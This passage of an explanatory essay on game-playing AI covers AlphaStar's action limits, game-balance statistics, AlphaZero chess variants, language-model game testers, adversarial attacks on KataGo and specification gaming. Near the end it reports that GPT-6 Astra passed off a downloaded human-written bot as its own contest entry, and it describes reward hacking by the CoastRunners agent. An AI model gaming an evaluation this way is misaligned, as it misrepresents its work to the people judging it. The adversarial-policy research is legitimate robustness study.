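where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% when the ratings are equal. Battle.net gave TLO an average rating of 6,336 over 200 matches. The model therefore predicts:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Estimated chance of beating TLO |
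|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 19% |

The earlier AlphaStar had beaten TLO 5–0, but he was not playing his usual race. The new limits may account for some of the difference, but the new version also had to handle four maps and all three races, so comparing the two results does not show how much the limits mattered. Each rating came from 30 games, which leaves a margin of error of about 250 points in either direction, even against evenly matched opponents.

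Opponents also did not know they were facing AlphaStar and could not study it over a long series, the way the games testers had studied the Quake agents. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would resist repeated attempts to exploit it. MaNa said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

### When more actions made AlphaStar worse

One test of the limits compared agents trained with different action rates, using one map, only Protoss and none of the exploiters. Agents reached a rating of 1,540 at the rate DeepMind had chosen. They did worse with fewer actions, but also with more.

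That second result must come from how agents learn. An agent that may act more often can always choose not to, so its best available strategy against the same opponents is at least as good as before. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions may have spent their training perfecting micro instead of exploring different strategies.

The explanation is plausible because once an agent has found an attack that wins through precise control, controlling that attack slightly better helps immediately, while a new strategy will probably lose at first. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the limits AlphaStar's style had been "a little bit degenerate". It often favoured a single unit and relied on one perfectly executed attack. He saw more varied strategies soon after DeepMind introduced the limits.

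If so, AlphaStar massed Stalkers in January partly because of how it learned, and not only because that was the best use of its speed. The evidence is incomplete, because the experiment measured the agents' strength but not what they had spent their training on, and TLO's impression comes from watching versions that may have differed in other ways.

The team also tested agents that imitated human games with and without the camera restriction. They beat the strongest standard built-in opponent 96% of the time without it and 87% with it, so they lost about three times as often when they had to move a camera. The test doesn't show how much the camera would matter against MaNa, because these agents had not gone through the league and their opponent was far weaker than a professional.

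### Can the contest be fair?

In his thesis on AlphaStar, Choi argues that changing how a player interacts with a game can change the game itself. With no time limit, chess becomes a problem of brute-force search, but given only a microsecond per move, it becomes one of writing fast code, with almost no room for planning. Choi therefore sees human-like limits mainly as a way to ensure that researchers study the problem they set out to study.

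Canaan and colleagues doubt that any set of limits could make a contest completely fair. They list seven ways a person and a program can differ: what they perceive, how they act, their experience of the game, the knowledge others have given them, their computing power, their emotions and fatigue, and their common sense. They argue that matching a human in all seven would require building something essentially human. AlphaStar's limits covered perception and action, but not the roughly 200 years of play that Vinyals estimated it had needed for training.

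They also point out that people are inconsistent about which advantages count as unfair. Players admire a human who knows more openings or stays calm under pressure, but may object when a machine has the same advantages.

Canaan and colleagues use this argument against deciding from one match whether a machine has human-level intelligence, and it is strong for that purpose. It is a weaker objection to testing a particular strategy. To find out whether a plan depends on accurate aim, researchers need to change only the aim.

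Such tests can be hard to interpret. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) warn in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* that removing a program's precise calculations often makes it much weaker, sometimes too weak to pass for a competent player. A program that plays badly without perfect aim may never have had a good strategy, or it may have had no chance to learn one that suits ordinary aim. Retraining the program with the limit in place, as DeepMind did with the delayed Quake agents, helps show which explanation is right.

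### Models that are too slow

All these programs learned one game and could choose an action in a fraction of a second. The general-purpose models of 2026 can attempt a game they have never seen, but they often take more than ten seconds to choose a single action. Some tests therefore pause the game while the model chooses its next action. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this in 34 browser games, so that the scores reflect a model's decisions and not its speed. Even with the pauses, the best model tested was far from human performance.

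In October 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck measured the effect of time more directly in *GYM-ANYTHING-RT*. They created 100 small games in which the scene keeps changing while the player thinks. In one, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys move in three dimensions. Each game has a counterpart with the same goal and controls that doesn't require the player to act in real time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 66.0% of the versions without time pressure but 9.0% of the real-time ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57.0% and 5.0%. One of the authors, who had not seen the games before, tried 20 of the real-time versions and solved nine.

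The researchers then slowed the real-time games down without changing them in any other way:

| Speed of the game | Games GPT-6 Astra solved |
|---|---|
| Normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| Paused while the model thinks | 75% |

At the slowest speed, ten seconds of thinking takes up about 0.16 seconds of game time, which is less than most human reaction times. Astra solved six times as many games at that speed as at normal speed, so its main problem was slow thinking. It did even better with the game paused, which suggests that continuous movement also causes some difficulty.

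More reasoning barely helped Astra in the real-time games, because any improvement in its decisions came with a longer delay. It solved 8% of them at a low reasoning effort setting and 9% at a very high one. In the paused games, the same change raised its score from 58% to 75%.

The most effective remedy at normal speed was to let Astra write code. With code, it solved 31% of the real-time games. In the keyboard game, it wrote a script that found the moving keys in the image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. A human player would rarely stop to write a program mid-game, but doing so is sensible for a model that needs ten seconds to click a key. Scripts work less well when they cannot reliably pick out the relevant details in the image, or when the model cannot prepare for what will happen next.

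## 2012 to 2026: game balance tuned to human skill

Designers set each unit's strength largely by watching people play, so they don't tune it for programs with superhuman control. Balancing a game means adjusting its numbers so that no side, unit or plan wins too often. Designers release a version, collect results, change a few numbers in an update called a patch, and repeat.

### What a win rate hides

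Blizzard wants each of StarCraft II's races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg) to have a fair chance against the others. Raw win rates from online games are a poor measure of this, because the matchmaking system pairs players who are about equally likely to win. If Protoss is too strong, Protoss players rise through the rankings until they meet better opponents and win only half their games again.

Suppose playing the Protoss race in *StarCraft II* adds 100 points to a player's rating. A Protoss player rated 2,000 then has the skill of a 1,900-rated player of another race, but still wins half of their games against opponents rated 2,000. The imbalance appears only when skill is estimated separately from race. Blizzard has described an "adjusted win percentage" that does this, but only in outline, so outsiders cannot check the calculation. Blizzard accepted results of up to about 55–45 as balanced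 and thought anything beyond 60–40 might need investigating.

The adjustment is difficult because most people play only one race. In *Talking Balance with David Kim* (2012), Blizzard's David Kim acknowledged that the strength of a player's race had been affecting their hidden skill rating, and said the company had found a more precise method.

Blizzard also considers tournaments, players' complaints and its designers' own games. GameSpot's *Blizzard balances Starcraft II* reports that the designers had a tool that staged battles between groups of units, but they told an audience in 2010 that the tool created a false sense of security because it ignored player strategy. A unit can win a staged battle and still be a poor choice if it arrives too late or leaves a base undefended.

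### One match-up, five levels of skill

Blizzard's *Developers Corner* (2010) gives adjusted win rates for North American players in five leagues, each of which held about a fifth of all players. The figures are for the first race named:

| League | Protoss v Terran | Protoss v Zerg | Terran v Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond (strongest) | 49.6% | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| Platinum | 56.3% | 47.3% | 44.5% |
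| Gold | 61.0% | 61.1% | 49.5% |
| Silver | 63.6% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Bronze (weakest) | 59.0% | 55.1% | 45.4% |

Protoss and Terran were almost exactly even in Diamond, but Protoss won nearly 64% of their games in Silver, with the same units and rules. No single change could easily balance both leagues. A patch that lowered Protoss's win rate against Terran by 14 points in every league would make Silver about even but leave Diamond Protoss players winning only 36% of those games.

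The other two columns show no clear trend, so skill is not the only influence. In November 2010, Blizzard found that Protoss won 58.0% of games against Terran in Korea's Diamond league and 48.3% in Europe's. The company warned that its figures shifted quickly as new strategies spread.

Balance can also differ between professionals and other players. A later post, *David Kim's Current Balance Thoughts*, reported that Protoss had a slight edge over Terran in online play, while Protoss professionals had won only 11 of 35 games against other races in the one major tournament then under way. An evenly matched race would do that badly about 2% of the time. Kim considered the sample too small for broad conclusions. That is reasonable, because a few players in poor form could produce the same result.

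Other games have the same problem. In Blizzard's team shooter Overwatch, a character called Symmetra typically had the highest win rate at every rank below Masters, but not at Masters and above, according to Blizzard's *Director's Take*. Jaffe (2013), in *Understanding Game Balance with Quantitative Methods*, studied a fighting game he helped design, PlayStation All-Stars Battle Royale. Weak players chose one of its 20 characters in 14% of their games, while skilled players chose him in less than 0.5%. He was among the least successful characters and did even worse as players improved.

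### When a developer changes a character

League of Legends is a team game much like Dota 2, with characters called champions. Before a match, players can ban champions they do not want to face. Riot Games' */dev* (2019), an article from the game's developer, sets out when the company will change a champion:

| Players | Too strong | Too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Average (lower 90%) | Wins over 54.5%, or over 52.5% if players ban it very often | Wins under 49% |
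| Skilled (top 10%) | Wins over 54%, or over 52% if players ban it very often | Wins under 49% |
| Elite (top 0.1%) | Players ban it in 45% of games | Players pick or ban it in under 5% |
| Professional | Teams pick or ban it in 90% of games on one patch, or 80% on two in a row | Teams pick or ban it in under 5% |

Riot weakens a champion that is too strong for any one of these four groups, but strengthens a champion only if it is too weak for all of them. It judges professional play by picks and bans rather than win rates because, according to Riot Games' */dev* article on professional play, at most about 200 professional matches are played on a patch. Even a champion that appeared in every match would have a win rate with a margin of error of about seven points either way.

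A year later, an update in Riot Games' */dev* series reported that 81% of champions were viable for average players, 87% for skilled players, 30% for elite players and 36% for professionals, and that 98% were viable for at least one of these groups. The lower figures for elite players and professionals partly reflect a change of measure, because a champion can win 49% of its games even if elite players rarely choose it.

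Riot also leaves some champions weak on purpose. For Wild Rift, the mobile version, Riot Games' */dev* series gives the example of Lee Sin, who is hard to play well. If he won only 47% of games at every level and few elite players chose him, Riot would probably not strengthen him, because champions like him can be punishing when they are strong.

A patch can also narrow the gap between skill levels. In September 2026, Wright, Haas and Earnest (2026), in *League of Legends Patch 26.18 Notes*, announced changes to Cassiopeia, who dominated professional play but was weaker for average players. One of her attacks does extra damage if the player sets it up correctly. Let *q* be the share of these attacks that a player sets up. The part of the damage that grows with her magical power changed from

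*0.10 + 0.55q* to *0.20 + 0.45q*

A player who sets up every attack gets 0.65 under either formula, while one who sets up half of them goes from 0.375 to 0.425, an increase of 13%. Riot made other changes to weaken Cassiopeia when professionals play her.

None of Riot's groups includes players better than the best professionals, so a champion that would be too strong only with superhuman control could pass every test.

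### How better control can make a third plan disappear

Vinyals and colleagues claim that StarCraft, which was designed around human limits, becomes a different game when those limits are removed. They do not test this directly, but Blizzard's league figures make it plausible. If balance changes between the Silver and Diamond leagues, it could well change again above the level of the best human players.

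A simple example shows how far the effects can spread. Suppose players choose among three plans, A, B and C. A beats C, C beats B, and B beats A, each by 1 point. As in rock-paper-scissors, players at equilibrium choose each plan a third of the time.

Now suppose that both players learn to control A better, which reduces B's advantage over A to *x*. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of the three plans. In equilibrium each plan must earn zero on average, or players would switch to whichever earned more:

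*Plan A: c − xb = 0*

*Plan B: xa − c = 0*

*Plan C: b − a = 0*

The shares must also add up to 1, so *a = b = 1 / (2 + x)* and *c = x / (2 + x)*. This gives:

| B's advantage over A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| Less than 0 (A beats B) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When B's advantage over A falls to 0.2, C nearly disappears, although it is as good against A and B as before. A player using A gains 1 point against C and now loses only 0.2 against B, so if C stayed common, everyone would switch to A. B becomes more popular even though it has got worse, because players now rarely meet C, the plan that beats it.

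If control improves a little further and A starts to beat B, A beats everything and only A remains. A designer might then conclude that B and C were badly designed, when all that changed was how well people controlled A.

The effect is smaller if only one player has the better control. If B's advantage is reduced to 0.2 for that player alone, their best mix is 45.5% A, 33.3% B and 21.2% C, which gains them about 0.12 points per game on average. The opponent should play B more often than A, but cannot avoid losing on average.

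### Stalkers and Immortals again

In AlphaStar's January 2019 matches, Immortals were the usual counter to massed Stalkers. Flying units could in turn counter Immortals, which cannot shoot them, but Stalkers can shoot flying units. If superhuman control reduces the Immortals' advantage over Stalkers, Immortals should become rarer, and so should flying units. If Stalkers start to beat Immortals, players may have little reason to build anything else.

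Some of this has support. AlphaStar used Stalkers to beat a strong group of Immortals, and TLO recalled that its early versions often relied on a single unit. Blizzard had also worried about Stalkers controlled by humans. In its 2010 post, it announced that the Zerg spell Fungal Growth would stop units from using Blink, because large numbers of "endlessly Blinking stalkers" could be very hard to deal with. AlphaStar's opponents were playing Protoss, so this change did not help them.

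The rest is inference, because nobody has published win rates for Stalkers against Immortals at different levels of control, or shown that flying units become rarer as control improves. StarCraft has far more than three plans, and some of them might beat even perfectly controlled Stalkers. MaNa's Immortals beat massed Stalkers in the live game.

How much Immortals gain from better control also matters. If Stalkers and Immortals gained equally, the Immortals' advantage might survive. Stalkers probably gain more because they can teleport out of danger. Researchers could check by training one group of agents with human limits and another without, then comparing which units each group builds and how those units fare against each other.

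### Restricted play

Machines can also help designers find such problems before people do. *Evaluating Competitive Game Balance with Restricted Play*, a 2012 paper by Jaffe, Miller and colleagues, proposed measuring how important part of a game is by making an agent play without it. The agent might have to avoid one card, for example, or choose its moves at random, while its opponent has no such limit. The more the agent's win rate falls, the more important the missing part is.

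In Jaffe's example from the card game Monsters Divided, a player who never used one particular card won only 11.54% of the time against an opponent who took advantage of this. If the game is otherwise even, the restriction lowers the player's win rate by about 38 percentage points, so the card is close to indispensable. Jaffe also compared players who chose for immediate gain with players who chose at random. The gap between their results indicates how much short-term tactics matter compared with long-term strategy.

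How much a player loses when an option is removed depends on how well the agents play everything else. In the three-plan example, suppose one player may not use C and the opponent knows it. When B's advantage over A is 1, the restricted player's best mix is one third A and two thirds B, which loses 0.33 points per game on average. When better control reduces B's advantage to 0.2, the best mix loses only 0.09. A designer who tested with superhuman agents would therefore conclude that C hardly mattered, even though human players would lose much more without it.

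Jaffe extended the method to whole metagames. For the fighting game Street Fighter IV, he calculated the best chance of winning for a player who had to use a particular character in a fixed share of games. Having to use a character that is too weak reduces that chance even if the player uses it only occasionally, but a player can use a character with a useful place in the metagame fairly often without reducing it.

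### Nine alternatives to chess

Tomašev and colleagues compared their nine chess variants with ordinary chess by training a new AlphaZero network for each set of rules. Each network then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. They chose each side's first ten moves partly at random to avoid repeating the same game, favouring the moves that AlphaZero's search had examined most.

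They measured White's advantage from moving first by counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The results for seven of the ten sets of rules were:

| Rules | White's score, 1 second per move | White's score, 1 minute per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Pawns can always move two squares (Torpedo) | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Pawns can move two squares from their first two ranks (Semi-torpedo) | 53.6% | 50.9% |
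| No castling | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Stalemate is a win | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Pawns can move only one square | 51.6% | 50.3% |
| Pawns can also move back | 51.1% | 50.1% |

Torpedo, Semi-torpedo, no-castling and stalemate-as-win chess had fewer draws than ordinary chess at both one second and one minute per move. But they were also less fair, because they gave White the largest advantages. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the team's later article, puts the probability that each of these variants really has fewer draws at 99.9% or more at the faster speed, but only at 87% or more at the slower one.

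When AlphaZero had one minute per move instead of one second, it drew more often under every set of rules, and White's score moved closer to 50%. The rules and the network were the same at both speeds, so this is unusually clean evidence that a game's balance depends on how well its players play. For example, counting stalemate as a win reduced draws by 2.4% at one second per move and by 0.8% at one minute. Vladimir Kramnik, who assessed the games, expected that rule to make little difference at a high level, because defenders can almost always manage without stalemate.

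The variants also changed which moves were sensible. To estimate the value of each piece, Tomašev and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted the result from piece counts alone:

*predicted result = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)*

Each *d* is one side's lead in the number of one type of piece, each *w* is the weight given to that lead, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1. Dividing each weight by the weight for pawns gives the piece's value in pawns. In ordinary chess a knight was worth 3.05 and a bishop 3.33, close to the values players learn. When pawns could move sideways, these fell to 1.80 and 1.98. In that version AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad exchange in ordinary chess.

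A designer may also want players to have many reasonable openings. The team estimated this from the probabilities *p* that AlphaZero's network gave to sequences of ten moves by each side. The number of equally likely sequences that would be just as varied is

*e^H*, where *H = −Σ p log p*

By this measure, ordinary chess had about 2.6 trillion plausible openings and Torpedo chess about 1.3 trillion. Chess with one-square pawn moves, which produced so many draws, also gave players the most choice, with about 82,000 trillion.

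Tomašev and colleagues assumed that positions AlphaZero found hard to calculate would also be hard for people, and said that human games would have to confirm this. The first no-castling tournament, held in Chennai in January 2020, had a winner in 89% of its games. That fits their assumption, but measuring how much the rule change contributed would require results for the same players under ordinary rules.

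### Language models as test players

AlphaZero needs new training for every set of rules, but a language model can read a rulebook and start playing, which makes it easier to test many versions of a game. *RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models to balance CivMini, a small strategy game in which an Empire with specialised units faces Nomads with fast cavalry. Twelve numbers, with about 19 billion possible combinations, control things such as health, damage and the cost of new units.

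For each combination it tries, RuleSmith has two language models play 16 to 64 games. It then calculates

*imbalance = |E − 0.5| + |N − 0.5| + 0.5D*

where *E*, *N* and *D* are the shares of Empire wins, Nomad wins and draws. An optimisation program uses the results so far to choose the next combination, and spends more games on the most promising ones. With the game's default numbers, the Empire won 11.3% of 300 games. After tuning, it won 47.6% of 500.

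The researchers then tested whether rules balanced for one pair of players suited another. They used a small and a large version of the same model. The table gives the Empire's wins in 100 games:

| Players used for tuning | Both small | Small Empire, large Nomads | Large Empire, small Nomads | Both large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both small | 48 | 32 | 73 | 55 |
| Small Empire, large Nomads | 81 | 47 | 91 | 75 |
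| Both large | 53 | 24 | 81 | 51 |

A change in the players' skill does not always upset a game's balance. Rules tuned to be fair between two small players stayed roughly fair between two large ones, and vice versa. The remaining differences could be chance, because the margin of error over 100 games is about ten percentage points either way.

Rules tuned for a weak Empire player and a strong Nomads player compensated the Empire for its player's weakness, so the Empire won 75 games when both players were strong. The same could happen if Blizzard tuned its races without adjusting for skill and weaker players happened to prefer one race.

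Tests with people were encouraging but small. Three participants played 60 games among themselves, and the Empire won 53.3%. The margin of error was about 13 points, so a substantial imbalance could have gone unnoticed. The participants also played 120 games against the models and won most of them. The Empire won about 44% of these games. *RuleSmith* acknowledges that balance depends on the population of players.

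*RuleSmith* describes AI Game Designer, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes changes to a game based on statistics from simulated play. *Minibal* (2026) keeps the rules fixed and makes the computer opponent aim for an even result instead of a win. In tests on seven board games, its best version often came close to perfect balance without prior information about the player it faced.

### Balanced for machines, unbalanced for people

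A designer who relied only on superhuman test players could make a game worse for people. In the example of the three plans, if B beats A by 1 point in human games but by only 0.2 in machine games, machines rarely use C. The designer might respond by strengthening B against A until B wins by 1 point in machine games. If the change adds the same 0.8 points in human games, B now beats A by 1.8 there. At the new equilibrium, people would use C 47.4% of the time and A and B 26.3% each.

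The designer could instead test with agents that have human limits, but AlphaStar's action limit showed that matching average human speed is not enough. The agents also need to make roughly the same mistakes as humans. Even then, human players keep improving. Blizzard strengthened Overwatch's Freja because her win rates were low after her release. As players got better with her, she became the most banned character in competitive games above Diamond rank.

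In *Balancing Multiplayer Games, Part 1*, the game designer David Sirlin calls balancing a "wicked problem" that resists complete mathematical analysis. Machine testing can quickly reveal a card that everyone needs or a side that nearly always wins. It does not refute Sirlin's claim, because people still have to judge the closer cases and decide which players a game should be fair for.

### Exploits as part of the game

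Designers leave some of the advantages that players find. In 2012 Protoss won 70% of games against Terran on one StarCraft II map, while Terran won only 37% against Zerg on another. Kim thought slight imbalances between maps made the game more interesting, and said "a lot of the fun" came from players developing new strategies to exploit them. Players could also refuse to play on some maps. The Traveller player who defended Eurisko's 1981 fleet argued more simply that it broke no rules.

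Riot's designers also like professional strategies to change from season to season, but they regret what teams discovered in 2017, which was that an earlier change to an item called Ardent Censer had made it very powerful. Riot had already weakened the item slightly, but most strategy at that year's world championship still revolved around protecting one damage-dealing player. Teams found a few counters, but not enough to restore variety. Riot Games explains that it now avoids large changes in the months before the championship because the tournament runs for six weeks on a single patch.

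Kim preferred to let players solve a problem themselves and to patch the game only if they could not. But leaving an overly strong strategy in place can discourage players from looking for others. For a long time after StarCraft II's release, top Protoss players concentrated on early all-out attacks from one or two bases. They began to explore the race's other options only after Blizzard weakened those attacks.

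## 2016 to 2026: strange play that was a mistake

A program that learns through self-play can also stop exploring too early, because it learns only about the positions its current way of playing leads to. It may therefore make a strange move because it has hardly ever seen that kind of position.

### What self-play leaves out

Suppose a type of position comes up in one self-play game out of 100,000, and the program evaluates it so badly that it always loses from there. The program loses only 0.001% of its games this way, so training does little to correct the mistake. But an opponent who can steer every game into such a position will win every time.

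A mistake may do even less harm in self-play, because the opponent is a copy with the same blind spot. If both sides evaluate a group of stones as safe, neither tries to capture it, and the program never learns that the group was in danger.

In theory, idealised forms of self-play settle on an equilibrium, but real programs train on only a tiny fraction of a game's positions, which can leave gaps in their play. MaNa may have exploited such a gap with repeated transport raids against AlphaStar. DeepMind later added exploiter agents to AlphaStar's training league to find other gaps.

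### The Dota bot that lost to the public

In August 2017 OpenAI's bot for one-on-one Dota 2 beat the professionals Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL 6–0, and SumaiL called it unbeatable. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), members of the public then played more than 1,000 games against it at an event where they could try anything. The first 50 people to beat the bot won prizes, and The Conversation reports that all of them used unusual strategies.

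OpenAI describes three methods that worked:

1. The player repeatedly lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase as soon as they appeared. Dozens of soldiers ended up following the player around the map, and the bot eventually lost its tower.
2. The player bought two items that made their hero faster than the bot's at the start, killed the bot once, and used the lead to kill it again.
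3. The player hit the bot with three to five spells in quick succession at the very beginning.

The third method took a lot of skill, so it is weaker evidence of a gap in the bot's training than the other two.

The professional Pajkatt had already won a game that week by buying a healing item, the magic wand, unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was normally very good at predicting who would win a fight, but it had never played an opponent who bought a wand that early. OpenAI added the purchase to the bot's training.

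One new version of the bot also looked odd because it lost a lot of health at the start of each game, and the team considered going back to an older version. Then they noticed that it played superbly afterwards and was luring other bots into attacking too aggressively. The trick depended on the opponent, and with more self-play the bot learned to counter it.

The other habit was casting spells out of the opponent's sight. A wand gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view, so hiding kept the opponent's wand weaker. OpenAI's team did not know this rule until SumaiL pointed out what the bot was doing.

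### How to train an opponent for KataGo

The public found the Dota bot's weaknesses by trial and error. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their program learned an adversarial policy, which is a strategy for beating one particular opponent, regardless of how well the strategy works against others.

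The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. In ordinary self-play, a program's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network instead. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights.

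A random player would lose every game to KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions. As it began to win, they switched to stronger versions, and then gave KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after 0.13% as much training as KataGo. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. The scoring rules KataGo used treat every stone left on the board as alive, so KataGo got no points for the territory around those stones. It had predicted a win by about 134 points on average.

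Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so this loss had more to do with scoring rules than with skill at Go. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, and the team trained a new adversary.

### The loop

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a closed loop of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. Wang and colleagues call this a cyclic attack.

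KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game, the adversary began to encircle KataGo's loop of stones at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the loop just before move 189, with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

The researchers tested whether the loop itself caused the error by taking a position from a real game and changing the colour of one stone, which broke the loop. The change altered the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the safety of any group, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

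The adversary used 600 simulations per move. Its win rate fell as KataGo searched more, but it stayed high:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two win rates have margins of error of more than ten percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

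### Beginners beat the adversary

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but it is a poor Go player that a beginner can beat. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also let the public play it online for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it had a rating of around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, because it still used KataGo's network to predict what people would do. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary also did worse against other versions of KataGo.

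A person can carry out the attack without a computer. According to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), the first to do so was Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team. Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then, without any computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked bot on an online Go server, a version of KataGo run by people outside the team.

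Pelrine also won after giving that bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other wins came against KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. These games show that the adversary had found a weakness a person could understand, not just an exact sequence of moves that confused one network.

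### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with such loops. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 simulations per move. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

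*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) attacked later versions of this defence and tested two new ones. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by learning a local rule that fails for large groups.

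All three defences failed against new attacks:

| Defence | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| Loop positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Loop positions, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% |
| Loop positions, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
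| Nine rounds of training | Loop | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

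The higher win rates in May 2024 do not mean that KataGo had become more vulnerable, because the attackers were different too. Training protected KataGo against attacks it had already trained against. After each of the nine rounds, it beat the latest adversary in most games if it used at least 16 simulations per move. But a new adversary could still win by making small changes to the loop that made no difference to a person.

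The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, and the original won 66% of them against the version that had gone through the rounds. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them, which limited how many rounds the team could run.

Most of the attacks took little computation compared with KataGo's own training. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version had used 9% as much. The transformer's attacker was an exception, having used more than four times as much computation as the transformer itself, but its success still shows that convolutional networks are not the only ones with this weakness. Tseng and colleagues also cite a network that combines both designs, which was more resistant to loop positions but still vulnerable. They think self-play is a likely cause, but they did not test a strong Go program that had learned in some other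 way.

People can still carry out some of these attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of games, includes one that Pelrine won by hand against the December 2023 version playing without search. More search makes the attack harder because the person must play more precisely.

### When the score is not the game

KataGo lost because it evaluated positions incorrectly. A program can also evaluate positions correctly and still play absurdly if its score rewards something its designers did not intend. This is called specification gaming, and Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic is an example.

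The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing each circle so that the targets had just reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

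Suppose one boat hits 30 targets on its way to the finish, and another goes in circles, hitting three targets each time around. The circling boat passes 30 targets on its eleventh circle and can keep going. Circling is the better way to maximize the score, and a deeper search would only confirm this.

DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best, unless they take a particular form. In that form, each position *s* has a value *Φ(s)*, and the reward for a move is the change in *Φ*. If there is no penalty for delay, the total reward for going from position *s₀* to position *sₙ* is

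*[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)*

Everything in between cancels out, so if *Φ* measures progress along the course, a boat that circles back to the same place earns nothing.

A language model did something similar in October 2026. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft*, describes StarSkirmish, a contest that gives each model an hour to write a bot for the original StarCraft. When its bot kept losing to human-written bots, GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest of them, and used it instead of its own. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

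Using *Stardust* was sensible if only winning counted, but the contest was supposed to compare bots the models had written themselves. Kotzer does not report Astra's exact instructions, so it is unclear whether the model broke an explicit rule or did something the rules did not cover. The licence for *Stardust* does forbid entering modified copies in StarCraft AI competitions without its author's written consent.

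### How to test a strange move

It helps to check what the program maximises before testing a strange move. The tests that follow take the objective as given, so the boat's circles would pass them all.

The simplest test is to let the program search deeper. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the adversary and returned to KataGo's last chance to win in each. With the original 1,600 simulations, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. With 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. But in five positions from games against the final adversary, it still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

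A move was probably an error if the program no longer chooses it after a deeper search. But it may be an error even if the program still chooses it, because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. An adversary can also learn to create threats that can only be detected by looking further ahead. When KataGo lost with 1,600 simulations, the capture came about 6.4 moves after its last chance to win, compared with about 8.4 moves when it lost with 10 million.

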